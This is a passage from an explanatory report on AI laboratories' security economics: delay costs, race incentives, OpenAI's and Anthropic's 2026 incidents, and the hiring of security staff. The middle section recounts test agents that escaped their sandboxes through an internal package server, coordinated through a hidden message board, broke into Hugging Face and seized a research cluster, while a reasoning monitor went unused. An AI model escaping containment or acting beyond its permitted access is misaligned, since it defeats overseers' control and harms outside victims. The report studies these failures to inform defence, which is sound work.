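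Suppose a laboratory is considering a security programme that would delay its next model, at a cost of $3 billion in lost business. The programme would cut the chance that someone steals the model's weights from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $20 billion and do another $40 billion of harm to other people, for instance through cyberattacks. All these numbers are invented. The expected benefit is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the cost of a theft:

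Company's losses only: 0.10 × $20 billion = $2 billion

Everyone's losses: 0.10 × $60 billion = $6 billion

The programme would lose the company $1 billion but leave society as a whole $3 billion better off. The company would break even if a theft cost it $30 billion, so courts, customers or regulators would need to make it pay for only a quarter of the $40 billion of harm to others.

A delay could cost a large laboratory billions of dollars. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. If a six-week delay set that growth back by six weeks, the company would take in about $2.6 billion less in a quarter of that size. The loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep buying the existing models.

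How much the programme lowers the chance of theft is much harder to estimate. If the reduction could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percentage points, the programme is worth between $1 billion and $4 billion to the company, and a manager can justify either decision by choosing an estimate. The cost of delay soon appears in the accounts. A year without a known theft also looks the same whether the security team did well, nobody tried to steal anything, or a thief went unnoticed.

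### How rivals make it worse

The cost of delay depends partly on what competitors do. Suppose $2 billion of the $3 billion is business lost to the laboratory's only rival, which faces the same choice. If both adopt the programme, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each only $1 billion. The table shows the results, again with invented numbers and including only the companies' own losses.

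| | Rival adopts the programme | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory adopts it | Each gains $1 billion | Laboratory loses $1 billion, rival gains $2 billion |
| Laboratory does not | Laboratory gains $2 billion, rival loses $1 billion | No change for either |

The laboratory is $1 billion better off without the programme, whatever the rival does. The rival's managers can make the same calculation, so neither company adopts the programme, although both would gain if both did. The public also benefits less when only one laboratory acts, because a thief can steal from the other instead.

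People in the industry describe much the same pressure. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. According to NDTV, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* pointed out that each new capability can help justify a stock-market listing or another round of funding.

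A shared minimum standard would make both companies adopt the programme at the same time, but it would not bind competitors abroad, so the delay would still put both companies at some disadvantage.

### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI is the best-documented case of managers weighing security against speed. In early 2023, an outsider took details of GPT-4 from its Slack channels but did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models.

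According to a New York Times account relayed in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), OpenAI's executives told all staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell law enforcement, because they believed the intruder had no link to a foreign government.

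Both decisions left out most of the possible harm to outsiders. A private hacker can sell a secret to a government, and a stolen method can make a hostile country's models more dangerous without exposing any customer's data.

That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI later dismissed him.

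Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. He said on a podcast that the company fired him after he raised his security concerns with the board. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns*, the company dismissed him for leaking information, and he considers the decision politically motivated. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Whatever the reason, the dismissal may have discouraged other employees from raising concerns with the board.

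Other OpenAI employees had been raising similar concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to NDTV, which carried the Reuters investigation of November 2026. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because so many employees could read the company's code. Some left meetings with top leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

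Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. These included its sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems.

In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI declared its "commitment to security excellence" and said it had funded 28 outside research projects on cybersecurity. Managers can support grants like these more easily than restrictions on their own staff, because grants cost money but do not delay a model.

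The critics spoke anonymously, and people unhappy with a company are more likely to talk to reporters. OpenAI replied that it was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. But OpenAI's own account of what went wrong in July 2026 supports part of the criticism.

### The unheeded emails and the Hugging Face incident

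Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*) reported in the New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives some months before the incident. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

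In July, models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models were running as agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve an answer. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks began to look for the answers elsewhere.

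OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and, in most cases, apart from one another. But their sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages and had its own connection to the internet. Agents used flaws in this server to get online and leave messages for other agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, exchanged messages through Artifactory and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this activity |
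| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Opened a security incident and blocked one route of attack |
| By 8 July | Got back online and rebuilt their message board | Rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests |
| 10–12 July | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 13–19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |
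| 20–21 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and announced it publicly |

The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May, so they treated the outage as a fault in one server and restarted the tests three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

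OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although engineers had improved that version using what they learned from the incident.

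OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives a rough idea of the expense of the missing safeguard. That expense is substantial across a whole laboratory, but here it would have applied to only one set of tests. After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It described the "great cost and delays" of bringing its research systems up to the new standard.

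The emails were about monitoring in general, so acting on them might not have protected this test. Even so, the executives had rejected a delay to release models on time, and a few months later they had to accept a longer delay.

### What OpenAI changed

In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of NDTV's sources. He has since taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. His position lets him order product teams to fix their own software, but he also has products to deliver, so he now has to manage part of the conflict between speed and security himself.

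It's less clear how long the engineers stayed. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reported only that OpenAI had asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time for security. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "code red" in which more than 250 people searched for and fixed flaws across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. A campaign like this can clear a backlog, but new flaws will accumulate if everyone then returns to their old work. OpenAI said in November that it was planning another campaign.

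Some of the changes are more lasting. OpenAI says it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly. It has also set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. After a top-priority alert, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they interrupt valuable research.

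OpenAI also pays outsiders more than it used to for reporting flaws. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws have more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Earlier in the year it had paid $6,500 to researchers who broke into some of its internal systems. A hundred payments at the new maximum would cost $17.2 million, far less than the cost of a delayed model.

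These changes did not immediately solve the problem. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that the company had found earlier cases it had missed. It paused training on its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Earlier that year, according to the two employees, executives had put the release date first.

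A spokesman told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI took all security reports seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its practices.

### Evidence from the other laboratories

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human intentions and values. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

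Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of issues alone is little guide to how much security improved, because an issue could be anything from a trivial flaw to one that exposes the model weights.

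Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial in a race" whose leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

In the example above, a company that acts alone loses money, so Anthropic's decision needs an explanation. Anthropic's managers may give more weight to harm to other people, or expect a theft to cost the company more than $20 billion. The delay may also have cost the company less than usual, because OpenAI had slowed some of its own training. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision.

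But Anthropic had several incidents that year. Four of its models reached real computer systems during tests, after an outside testing partner mistakenly left the internet connection on. Separately, a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any model weights.

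Much less is public about how managers at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI make these decisions. Google and Meta have both disclosed that models attacked outside systems during testing. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed with Amodei's September call to slow down. None of this shows whether their security teams win internal arguments. OpenAI looks worst partly because its employees showed reporters their messages, though it has also had the most known incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told Frenkel and colleagues that its security had been very bad but that other AI companies were not much better.

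### What makes managers act?

Incidents have the clearest effect on managers, but not always. Employees went on complaining for years after the 2023 intrusion, whereas OpenAI stopped training within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The later incident had a victim outside the company and drew questions from state and federal officials, including the White House. The models had also become more dangerous by then, so publicity can't explain the whole difference.

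Still, the comparison suggests that a security team gains most from an incident that outsiders know about. A laboratory could get some of this benefit without the harm by hiring people to stage a theft and showing the results to the board. If a competitor publishes enough detail about its own incident, learning from that costs even less.

Customers want the laboratory to protect their own data, but they lose little if someone steals the weights. OpenAI reassured them in August that the Hugging Face incident had not affected customer data. Large customers could still ask how the laboratory protects its weights before signing a contract, particularly banks and utilities that attackers might target with a stolen model.

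Recruits may have more influence. Amodei says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Thezvi, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the method usually does good but worries that candidates may exaggerate their reasons to please Anthropic. The method would also work poorly for security measures that researchers dislike.

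A government contract gives managers a more direct financial reason to adopt the programme. In the invented example, the programme costs the company $1 billion, so adopting it would pay off if it were required for a contract worth more than $1 billion in profit. The government would have to name the model weights and the research network in its requirements, since a FedRAMP assessment can leave that network out.

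State laws have so far put little pressure on managers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but set no minimum standard. One legal commentator it cites thought the Hugging Face incident would not have met the threshold for a mandatory report.

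### What a stock-market listing does

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to file an S-1, a document that sets out its finances and risks. Anthropic's 2026 filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. The risks include theft by states and by insiders, job applicants with false identities, and outside pressure on employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

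Anthropic's IPO filing gives investors some reasons to favour security and others to favour speed. The company disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property, and warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*). It also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

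Listing on a stock exchange raises the cost of a theft to the company's owners. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. If news of a theft reduced a $1 trillion valuation by 3 per cent, the owners would lose $30 billion, the loss at which the invented programme breaks even. But shareholders may react just as strongly to a late model, and they will hear about a delay sooner than about a theft.

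The length of a risk section is a poor measure of a company's concern. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compared Anthropic's 93 pages of risks with 38 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Lawyers list risks partly to protect a company from later claims that it misled investors, and a long list can provide that protection even if the company adds no security measures. Investors would learn more from a few regularly published figures, such as how many people can copy the model weights and how long the last test theft went undetected.

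Insurance could also make managers take theft more seriously, because an insurer can charge more or refuse cover if a company's defences are weak. But Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could still cover smaller losses and set conditions for doing so, but the company would still not take the largest harms into account.

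### Who can say no?

Directors with a background in security can ask questions that other directors would miss. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, has served on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024. His presence did not prevent the events of 2026, and it is not publicly known whether the employees' warnings reached him. Directors usually learn only what managers choose to report, so the chief information security officer (CISO) should meet the committee regularly without other executives present, and employees should be able to contact the committee directly.

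Anthropic has an executive risk council, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A council of executives can settle disputes between departments quickly, but most of its members may also have launch dates to meet.

Giving the CISO the power to stop a launch is a stronger measure, because a product manager with a deadline can ignore a CISO who can only advise. RAND's benchmark for Security Level 4 includes a security team that can veto product decisions. At OpenAI, employees said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the CISO, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

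A CISO who has a veto and takes the blame for thefts but not for delays will say no too often, and colleagues will soon start to hide their plans. One solution is to let the CISO stop a launch or a training run, and let the chief executive overrule the decision only in writing, with a copy to the board. The chief executive can still take a risk, but can no longer do so by ignoring an email from the CISO. OpenAI's new rules on pausing runs are a step in this direction, although stopping a run is a different decision from stopping a launch.

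### Measures that cost researchers little

A security team doesn't have to ask for everything at once. In the invented example, each percentage point off the chance of theft is worth $200 million to the company and $600 million to society. The whole programme costs $300 million per point, so managers reject it. But the average may hide some bargains:

| Part of the programme | Cost | Fall in the chance of theft | Cost per point | Worth it for the company? | Worth it for society? |
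|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper measures | $0.5 billion | 5 points | $100 million | Yes | Yes |
| Expensive measures | $2.5 billion | 5 points | $500 million | No | Yes |

If the team presents the measures separately, managers can approve the cheaper ones out of self-interest, and only the expensive ones then depend on law, contracts or public spirit. Managers may approve the cheaper measures and consider the matter closed, so the team should state what risk would remain.

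Many security measures run in the background and take little of researchers' time. OpenAI's AI systems sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. The systems also search for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, and check new code for flaws. Researchers notice these checks only when one finds a problem.

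Such tools save time only if they are accurate. In OpenAI's campaign, 37 per cent of the reported flaws were duplicates, which engineers would otherwise have investigated twice. The false-positive rate fell to 0.81 per cent after the system tried to reproduce each flaw in a running copy of the software. The AI agents wrote all the repairs, and the company reversed only 0.53 per cent of them. OpenAI reported these figures itself and sells some of the tools involved, but other laboratories can run the same test on their own code.

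Better defaults can also help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the standing instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT. The models' tendency to attack the company's infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Using those settings would have taken little work, though they could hide some of a model's abilities in a test meant to measure them fully. Other easy measures include permissions that expire automatically and blocks on uploads to personal accounts.

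Isolation is much more disruptive. OpenAI had to move its research workloads one by one into stricter environments, and many were still paused in August. It moved safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because a security programme that delays safety research loses some of its natural supporters. New projects should start in the stricter environment, since moving them later takes more work.

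### Is speed a form of protection?

Some people in the industry argue that moving fast makes a laboratory safer. OpenAI has developed this argument the furthest. It says a company can give AI agents direct access to its own code and use the newest models to find flaws. Attackers, it says, have to rely mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which OpenAI considers a few months behind. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman argued that companies that act decisively can make the internet more secure than it has ever been.

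There is good evidence for part of this. AI has helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix many flaws, and it would be a mistake for a laboratory not to use its best models for defence. But attackers don't always use weaker tools. The researchers who broke into OpenAI's systems in July used a model from Anthropic, and someone who stole a frontier model would have the newest tool available. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on advanced models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

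The argument is also more about how fast a laboratory fixes flaws than how fast it trains new models. OpenAI's code red was fast, but it took engineers away from other work. A laboratory can repair its systems quickly and still delay its next training run.

A second version of the argument is about the lead over other countries. Amodei puts the US lead over major Chinese developers at six to 12 months at most. A delay uses up part of that lead, but a theft could use up much more. Suppose the lead is nine months, or 39 weeks, and a theft would wipe it out. A six-week delay would then have to cut the chance of theft by more than about 15 percentage points (6 ÷ 39) to preserve more of the lead than it used up.

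The invented programme, with its 10-point cut, would fail this test if it protected only one model. But secure clusters and repaired software also protect later models. If they protected three models, a cut of about 5 points for each would be enough. The case for speed is somewhat weaker if the delay is short or the leading models would be especially dangerous if stolen, and stronger if a thief would lack the chips to make full use of the weights.

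A laboratory can also give its defenders a head start without training models faster. Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research on improving the capabilities of future AI systems, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

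## Why are security specialists hard to recruit, and how can laboratories find them?

Pausing training improves a laboratory's security only if someone does the security work during the pause. Meeting a baseline requires several kinds of specialist, some of whom are hard to hire at any salary.

### What jobs does a baseline create?

Infrastructure and hardware security engineers protect the machines that hold the weights. They make sure that a server starts up with only approved software and can prove this to other machines (attestation). Otherwise an intruder could alter the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, and bypass the controls above it. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* advertises a job building these defences. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) advertises a job attacking them, ideally for someone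 who has experience of causing errors in chips and working out secrets from their physical behaviour.

Detection and response staff write the rules that flag suspicious activity and handle the resulting alerts. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* role covers stolen intellectual property, misuse of access and new risks in AI infrastructure. When an alert concerns a colleague, an investigator has to read logs and talk to people. Anthropic wants its *Insider Risk Investigator* to have three to five years' experience of investigative interviews, which few engineers have.

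OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* job combines physical security and counterintelligence to protect unreleased products and confidential hardware. The investigator compares visitor logs, shipping records and suppliers' behaviour to find leaks, tampering or surveillance. OpenAI's *Risk Analyst, Corporate Security* (2026) is in a neighbouring team and pays less. A laboratory also needs people who can write security controls, collect evidence that the controls work and deal with auditors.

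| Job | Laboratory | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Platform hardware security engineer | Anthropic | $405,000 |
| Offensive hardware security engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–405,000 |
| Secure manufacturing investigator | OpenAI | $288,000–425,000 plus equity |
| Insider threat detection engineer | OpenAI | $266,000–385,000 plus equity |
| Insider risk investigator | Anthropic | $245,000–305,000 |
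| Corporate security risk analyst | OpenAI | $142,500–245,000 plus equity |

### Is there a general shortage of security staff?

ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security professionals, used to publish an annual "workforce gap", which reached 4.8 million people worldwide in 2024. *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* (Bradbury, 2024) explained that this was the difference between the workforce organisations needed to be secure and the skilled people available, not a count of vacancies. In 2024 the gap grew by 19 per cent, while the workforce barely grew and a quarter of companies laid off security staff. The figure annoyed people who had spent months looking for work. *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* (Ross, 2025) listed four published estimates of the shortage, from 2.8 million to 4.8 million, and concluded that nobody knew the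 exact number.

ISC2's latest study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), leaves out the workforce gap because respondents now considered missing skills more important than missing people. Of the 16,029 participants, 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 per cent a year earlier, and AI was the skill they most often lacked. When asked about the causes, 30 per cent said they couldn't find people with the right skills and 29 per cent said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people. Rich laboratories have the budget but still struggle to find people with the right skills.

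SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) likewise found that 60 per cent of organisations thought their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certification, so both benefit from such findings, but job advertisements support the same conclusion.

The staffing firm CyberSN counted 235,786 security job postings by US employers from January to September 2026, 26 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). But postings were unusually high in 2025, and Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) put the fall since 2024 at only about 4 per cent. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled over the year to about 2,400, still only 1 per cent of the total.

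These counts are only a rough guide to demand, because the same title can describe different work and some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, as recruiters admitted to one of Bradbury's sources. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) that companies lack help with advertising and filling AI security jobs. ISC2 hopes to offer them toolkits by spring 2027.

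A laboratory should therefore find it fairly easy to hire good general security engineers. In ISC2's study, a third of respondents in cloud services reported layoffs of security staff, and some of those laid off will have protected large computing clusters similar to a laboratory's.

### Why the right combination is rare

The hardest people to find know both how AI models are trained and how to defend a network against a state. Suppose 100,000 security engineers are experienced enough for a senior job. If 5 per cent of them have defended against states, 5 per cent have worked on AI training systems and 10 per cent know firmware, and these skills are independent, then only 25 people have all three:

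100,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 25

The figures are invented, and the skills probably overlap more than this at large cloud companies. But a laboratory that insists on candidates with all the skills will leave posts empty for a long time.

A laboratory can instead assemble the combination of skills across a team. RAND's benchmark for SL3 requires only one member of the security team to have hands-on experience of state-level hacking. Laboratories' job advertisements are also flexible about AI experience. Anthropic lists earlier work on AI infrastructure as preferred, not required, for its offensive hardware security job, and OpenAI asks for people who can adapt familiar security frameworks to AI. This is sensible, because a laboratory has many people who can teach a security engineer how models are trained but few who can teach counterintelligence, and much of what governments know about foreign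 spies is classified.

People with that knowledge often have a security clearance, which they may have to give up if they move to a laboratory without classified contracts. Government agencies and contractors want the same people. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, expects a surge in demand for AI specialists who have one. Anthropic lists a Top Secret clearance among the criteria for one job advertised at $300,000 to $320,000.

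Laboratories can make the search harder than necessary. Anthropic prefers candidates for its offensive hardware job who have given at least five talks as first author at leading security conferences. Somebody who spent ten years breaking into hardware for an intelligence agency may have given none because the work was secret. A practical test, such as finding a flaw planted in a server's firmware, would be fairer to that candidate and more informative for the laboratory.

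Experienced candidates also want enough authority to do the job. Anthropic expects its offensive engineer to make sure that every flaw they find is fixed in production and never returns, and to add security controls "without impacting training performance". A good candidate will ask who decides when those two duties conflict. If the head of training always decides, a higher salary may not persuade them, because they would take the blame for flaws they had no power to fix.

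There is little direct evidence that candidates turn down laboratories for this reason. ISC2 found that security professionals liked their work but did not necessarily feel the same about their employers, and warned that retention could become a problem once the job market improves. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, told Help Net Security that security roles need "executive champions, decision-makers, and budget approval". Before a candidate accepts, a laboratory could state in writing which decisions the person can make alone and which executive can overrule them.

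### How laboratories fill the posts

The advertisements show where laboratories look for security staff. For its insider risk job, Anthropic values experience in government, defence or other high-security settings. OpenAI wants its manufacturing investigator to have worked on sensitive programmes, such as classified projects or hardware development. For the hardware jobs, Anthropic also looks for people who have secured large cloud systems, who are mostly staff of the big technology companies.

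Laboratories can fill security roles more quickly by moving engineers from other teams, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. These engineers already know the code and have passed the company's vetting, so they can start fixing flaws almost immediately. They are less useful for jobs that require years of experience outside software, such as interviewing a suspected thief or inspecting a shielded room.

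A laboratory can also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Bounties attract many people with different skills, and the laboratory pays only when somebody finds a weakness. But most bounty hunters can test only what they can reach from outside, so they will rarely discover that one engineer acting alone can copy the weights. A hired testing team can look for this kind of weakness because it can start with an employee's login. Help Net Security reports that US advertisements for penetration testers fell by nearly half in a year, so testers may also be easier to find now.

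Commercial testers can't fully imitate a leading intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, partly to learn which security measures laboratories found hardest to adopt. They propose, among other measures, giving AI developers more access to the government's own penetration testers. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers, physically break in and deceive staff. A laboratory would benefit from skills it can't hire, but its own staff would still have to fix whatever the testers found.

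### How many people would a laboratory of 3,000 need?

Under RAND's SL3 minimum of 5 per cent of headcount, a laboratory with 3,000 staff would have a security team of 150. The laboratory can check this figure by estimating how many people its security work requires.

Suppose a laboratory has three sites and wants to put RAND's 262 proposed SL3 controls in place within a year. Each employee works 220 days a year, and the laboratory rounds every fraction of an employee up to a whole one. The amounts of work are guesses.

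| Work | Assumptions | Days a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building controls | 262 controls, 20 days each on average | 5,240 | 24 |
| Watching alerts | Two people on duty at all times, in eight-hour shifts | 2,190 | 10 |
| Reviewing changes to the software around the weights | 2,600 changes, half a day each | 1,300 | 6 |
| Testing and documenting controls | 262 controls, three days each | 786 | 4 |
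| Vetting recruits | 750 recruits, one day each | 750 | 4 |
| Investigating possible insiders | 30 alerts a month, of which 24 take half a day and six take five days | 504 | 3 |
| Attacking the laboratory's own defences | A permanent team of six | 1,320 | 6 |
| Physical security and counterintelligence | Two specialists at each site | 1,320 | 6 |
| Management | One manager for every eight people | | 8 |
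| **Total** | | | **71** |

The total is less than half of RAND's minimum of 150, but the table leaves out a lot of ordinary security work, such as protecting the products that customers use, managing staff laptops and accounts, checking suppliers and fixing newly discovered flaws. That work could easily occupy the other 79 people, so RAND's figure looks reasonable. Guards would be extra. One post staffed around the clock needs five guards, so two posts at each of the three sites would need 30. The laboratory could hire them through a contractor.

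The result depends most on how long an average control takes to build. If it takes 40 days instead of 20, the total rises from 71 to 98. Much of this work ends after the first year, so the laboratory could temporarily transfer engineers from other teams to do part of it.

Salaries are affordable for a large laboratory. The midpoints of the six salary ranges above average about $320,000, so 150 people would cost $48 million a year. If equity and benefits double that, the total is about $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Finding the people is harder. If the laboratory starts with 80 security staff and loses 10 per cent of its team during the year, it has to hire about 80 people to reach 150, or roughly three every two weeks.

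### How much of the work can AI do?

AI tools already do much of the initial sorting of alerts, and they find flaws faster than people can. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that an AI agent found 13 security problems with his personal website in 15 minutes, then spent another hour working on them. A laboratory's systems are far more complicated, and a careless repair could stop a training run that costs millions of dollars.

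Searching for software flaws faster can also create more work for the people who fix them. OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, an initiative that, according to Axios, helps open-source maintainers manage and fix flaws that AI tools have found. Laboratories depend on a lot of open-source software, so they are also exposed when maintainers fall behind on repairs.

OpenAI has begun to let software respond automatically to some alerts, but people still make the high-impact decisions. A Singapore government survey of 1,000 organisations that use AI tools similarly found that AI reduces the workload but people still have to judge whether a threat is genuine, according to The Straits Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*. Respondents rated the ability to weigh security risks against business priorities highest. In a laboratory, for instance, somebody has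 to decide whether an odd transfer of data justifies stopping a training run.

If AI halved the time needed to build and test controls and let one person watch the alerts instead of two, the total in the estimate above would fall from 71 to 50, or by about 30 per cent. The laboratory would save little on investigations, because the estimate already allows only half a day for most alerts and the rest involve interviews and judgement. If all 360 alerts a year took a week each, the laboratory would need nine investigators instead of three.

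The calculation keeps all six people who review changes to the software around the weights. AI can help them find mistakes, but it would be unwise to let a model approve changes to the system that protects its own weights. A laboratory would also have to spend some of the time it saved on supervising its AI agents, a job that barely existed a few years ago.

### Routes into the field

AI is most likely to replace the simpler tasks that junior analysts used to learn from. SANS Institute reports that AI is already reshaping entry-level roles. If every laboratory hires only people with five or eight years' experience, fewer people will get that experience, and the shortage of senior staff will get worse. A laboratory could keep some trainee posts and have the trainees check a sample of the alerts that AI has dismissed. The trainees would learn to investigate, and the laboratory would find out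 how often the AI dismisses alerts wrongly.

Fellowships can help experienced engineers move into AI security. MATS, a programme that pairs fellows with mentors in AI safety and security, has a stream run by the SL5 Task Force. Fellows in this stream can work on the physical security of data centres, isolated networks, supply chains or the next version of the SL5 standard. Applicants need at least three years in security engineering, infrastructure or a related field, and must have led a project. AI research experience and practical knowledge of secure rooms are welcome but optional. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, was a MATS fellow in 2023.

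This route will produce only a few specialists, and MATS intends the stream for future founders and project leaders, so it won't supply the ten people a laboratory needs to watch alerts around the clock.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, reaches people who haven't yet chosen security work. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview about past breaches and the people who try to steal model weights. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists security jobs at Anthropic, xAI and the task force's organisation, Security Level 5. These channels mainly reach people who already care about the risks of AI, so laboratories should also recruit at security conferences and among people leaving the armed forces.

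Secondments could help laboratories get the skills that are hardest to recruit. A government agency would lend a counterintelligence officer or hardware specialist to a laboratory for a year and keep paying them, so they could probably keep their clearance. The specialist could train the laboratory's staff in general methods without revealing classified information, and would return to the agency knowing how AI development works. The agency would lose a scarce specialist for the year, and the laboratory would have to trust a government employee with some of its secrets. Both sides should agree in advance what the specialist may report back and whether the laboratory may offer them a permanent job.

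## What have laboratories promised, and who checks?

Outsiders may not know how well a laboratory protects its models, even if it has a good security team. Most of what the public knows comes from policies that the companies wrote themselves. A few laws now require such policies, and two break-ins in 2026 provided some independent evidence about the companies' defences.

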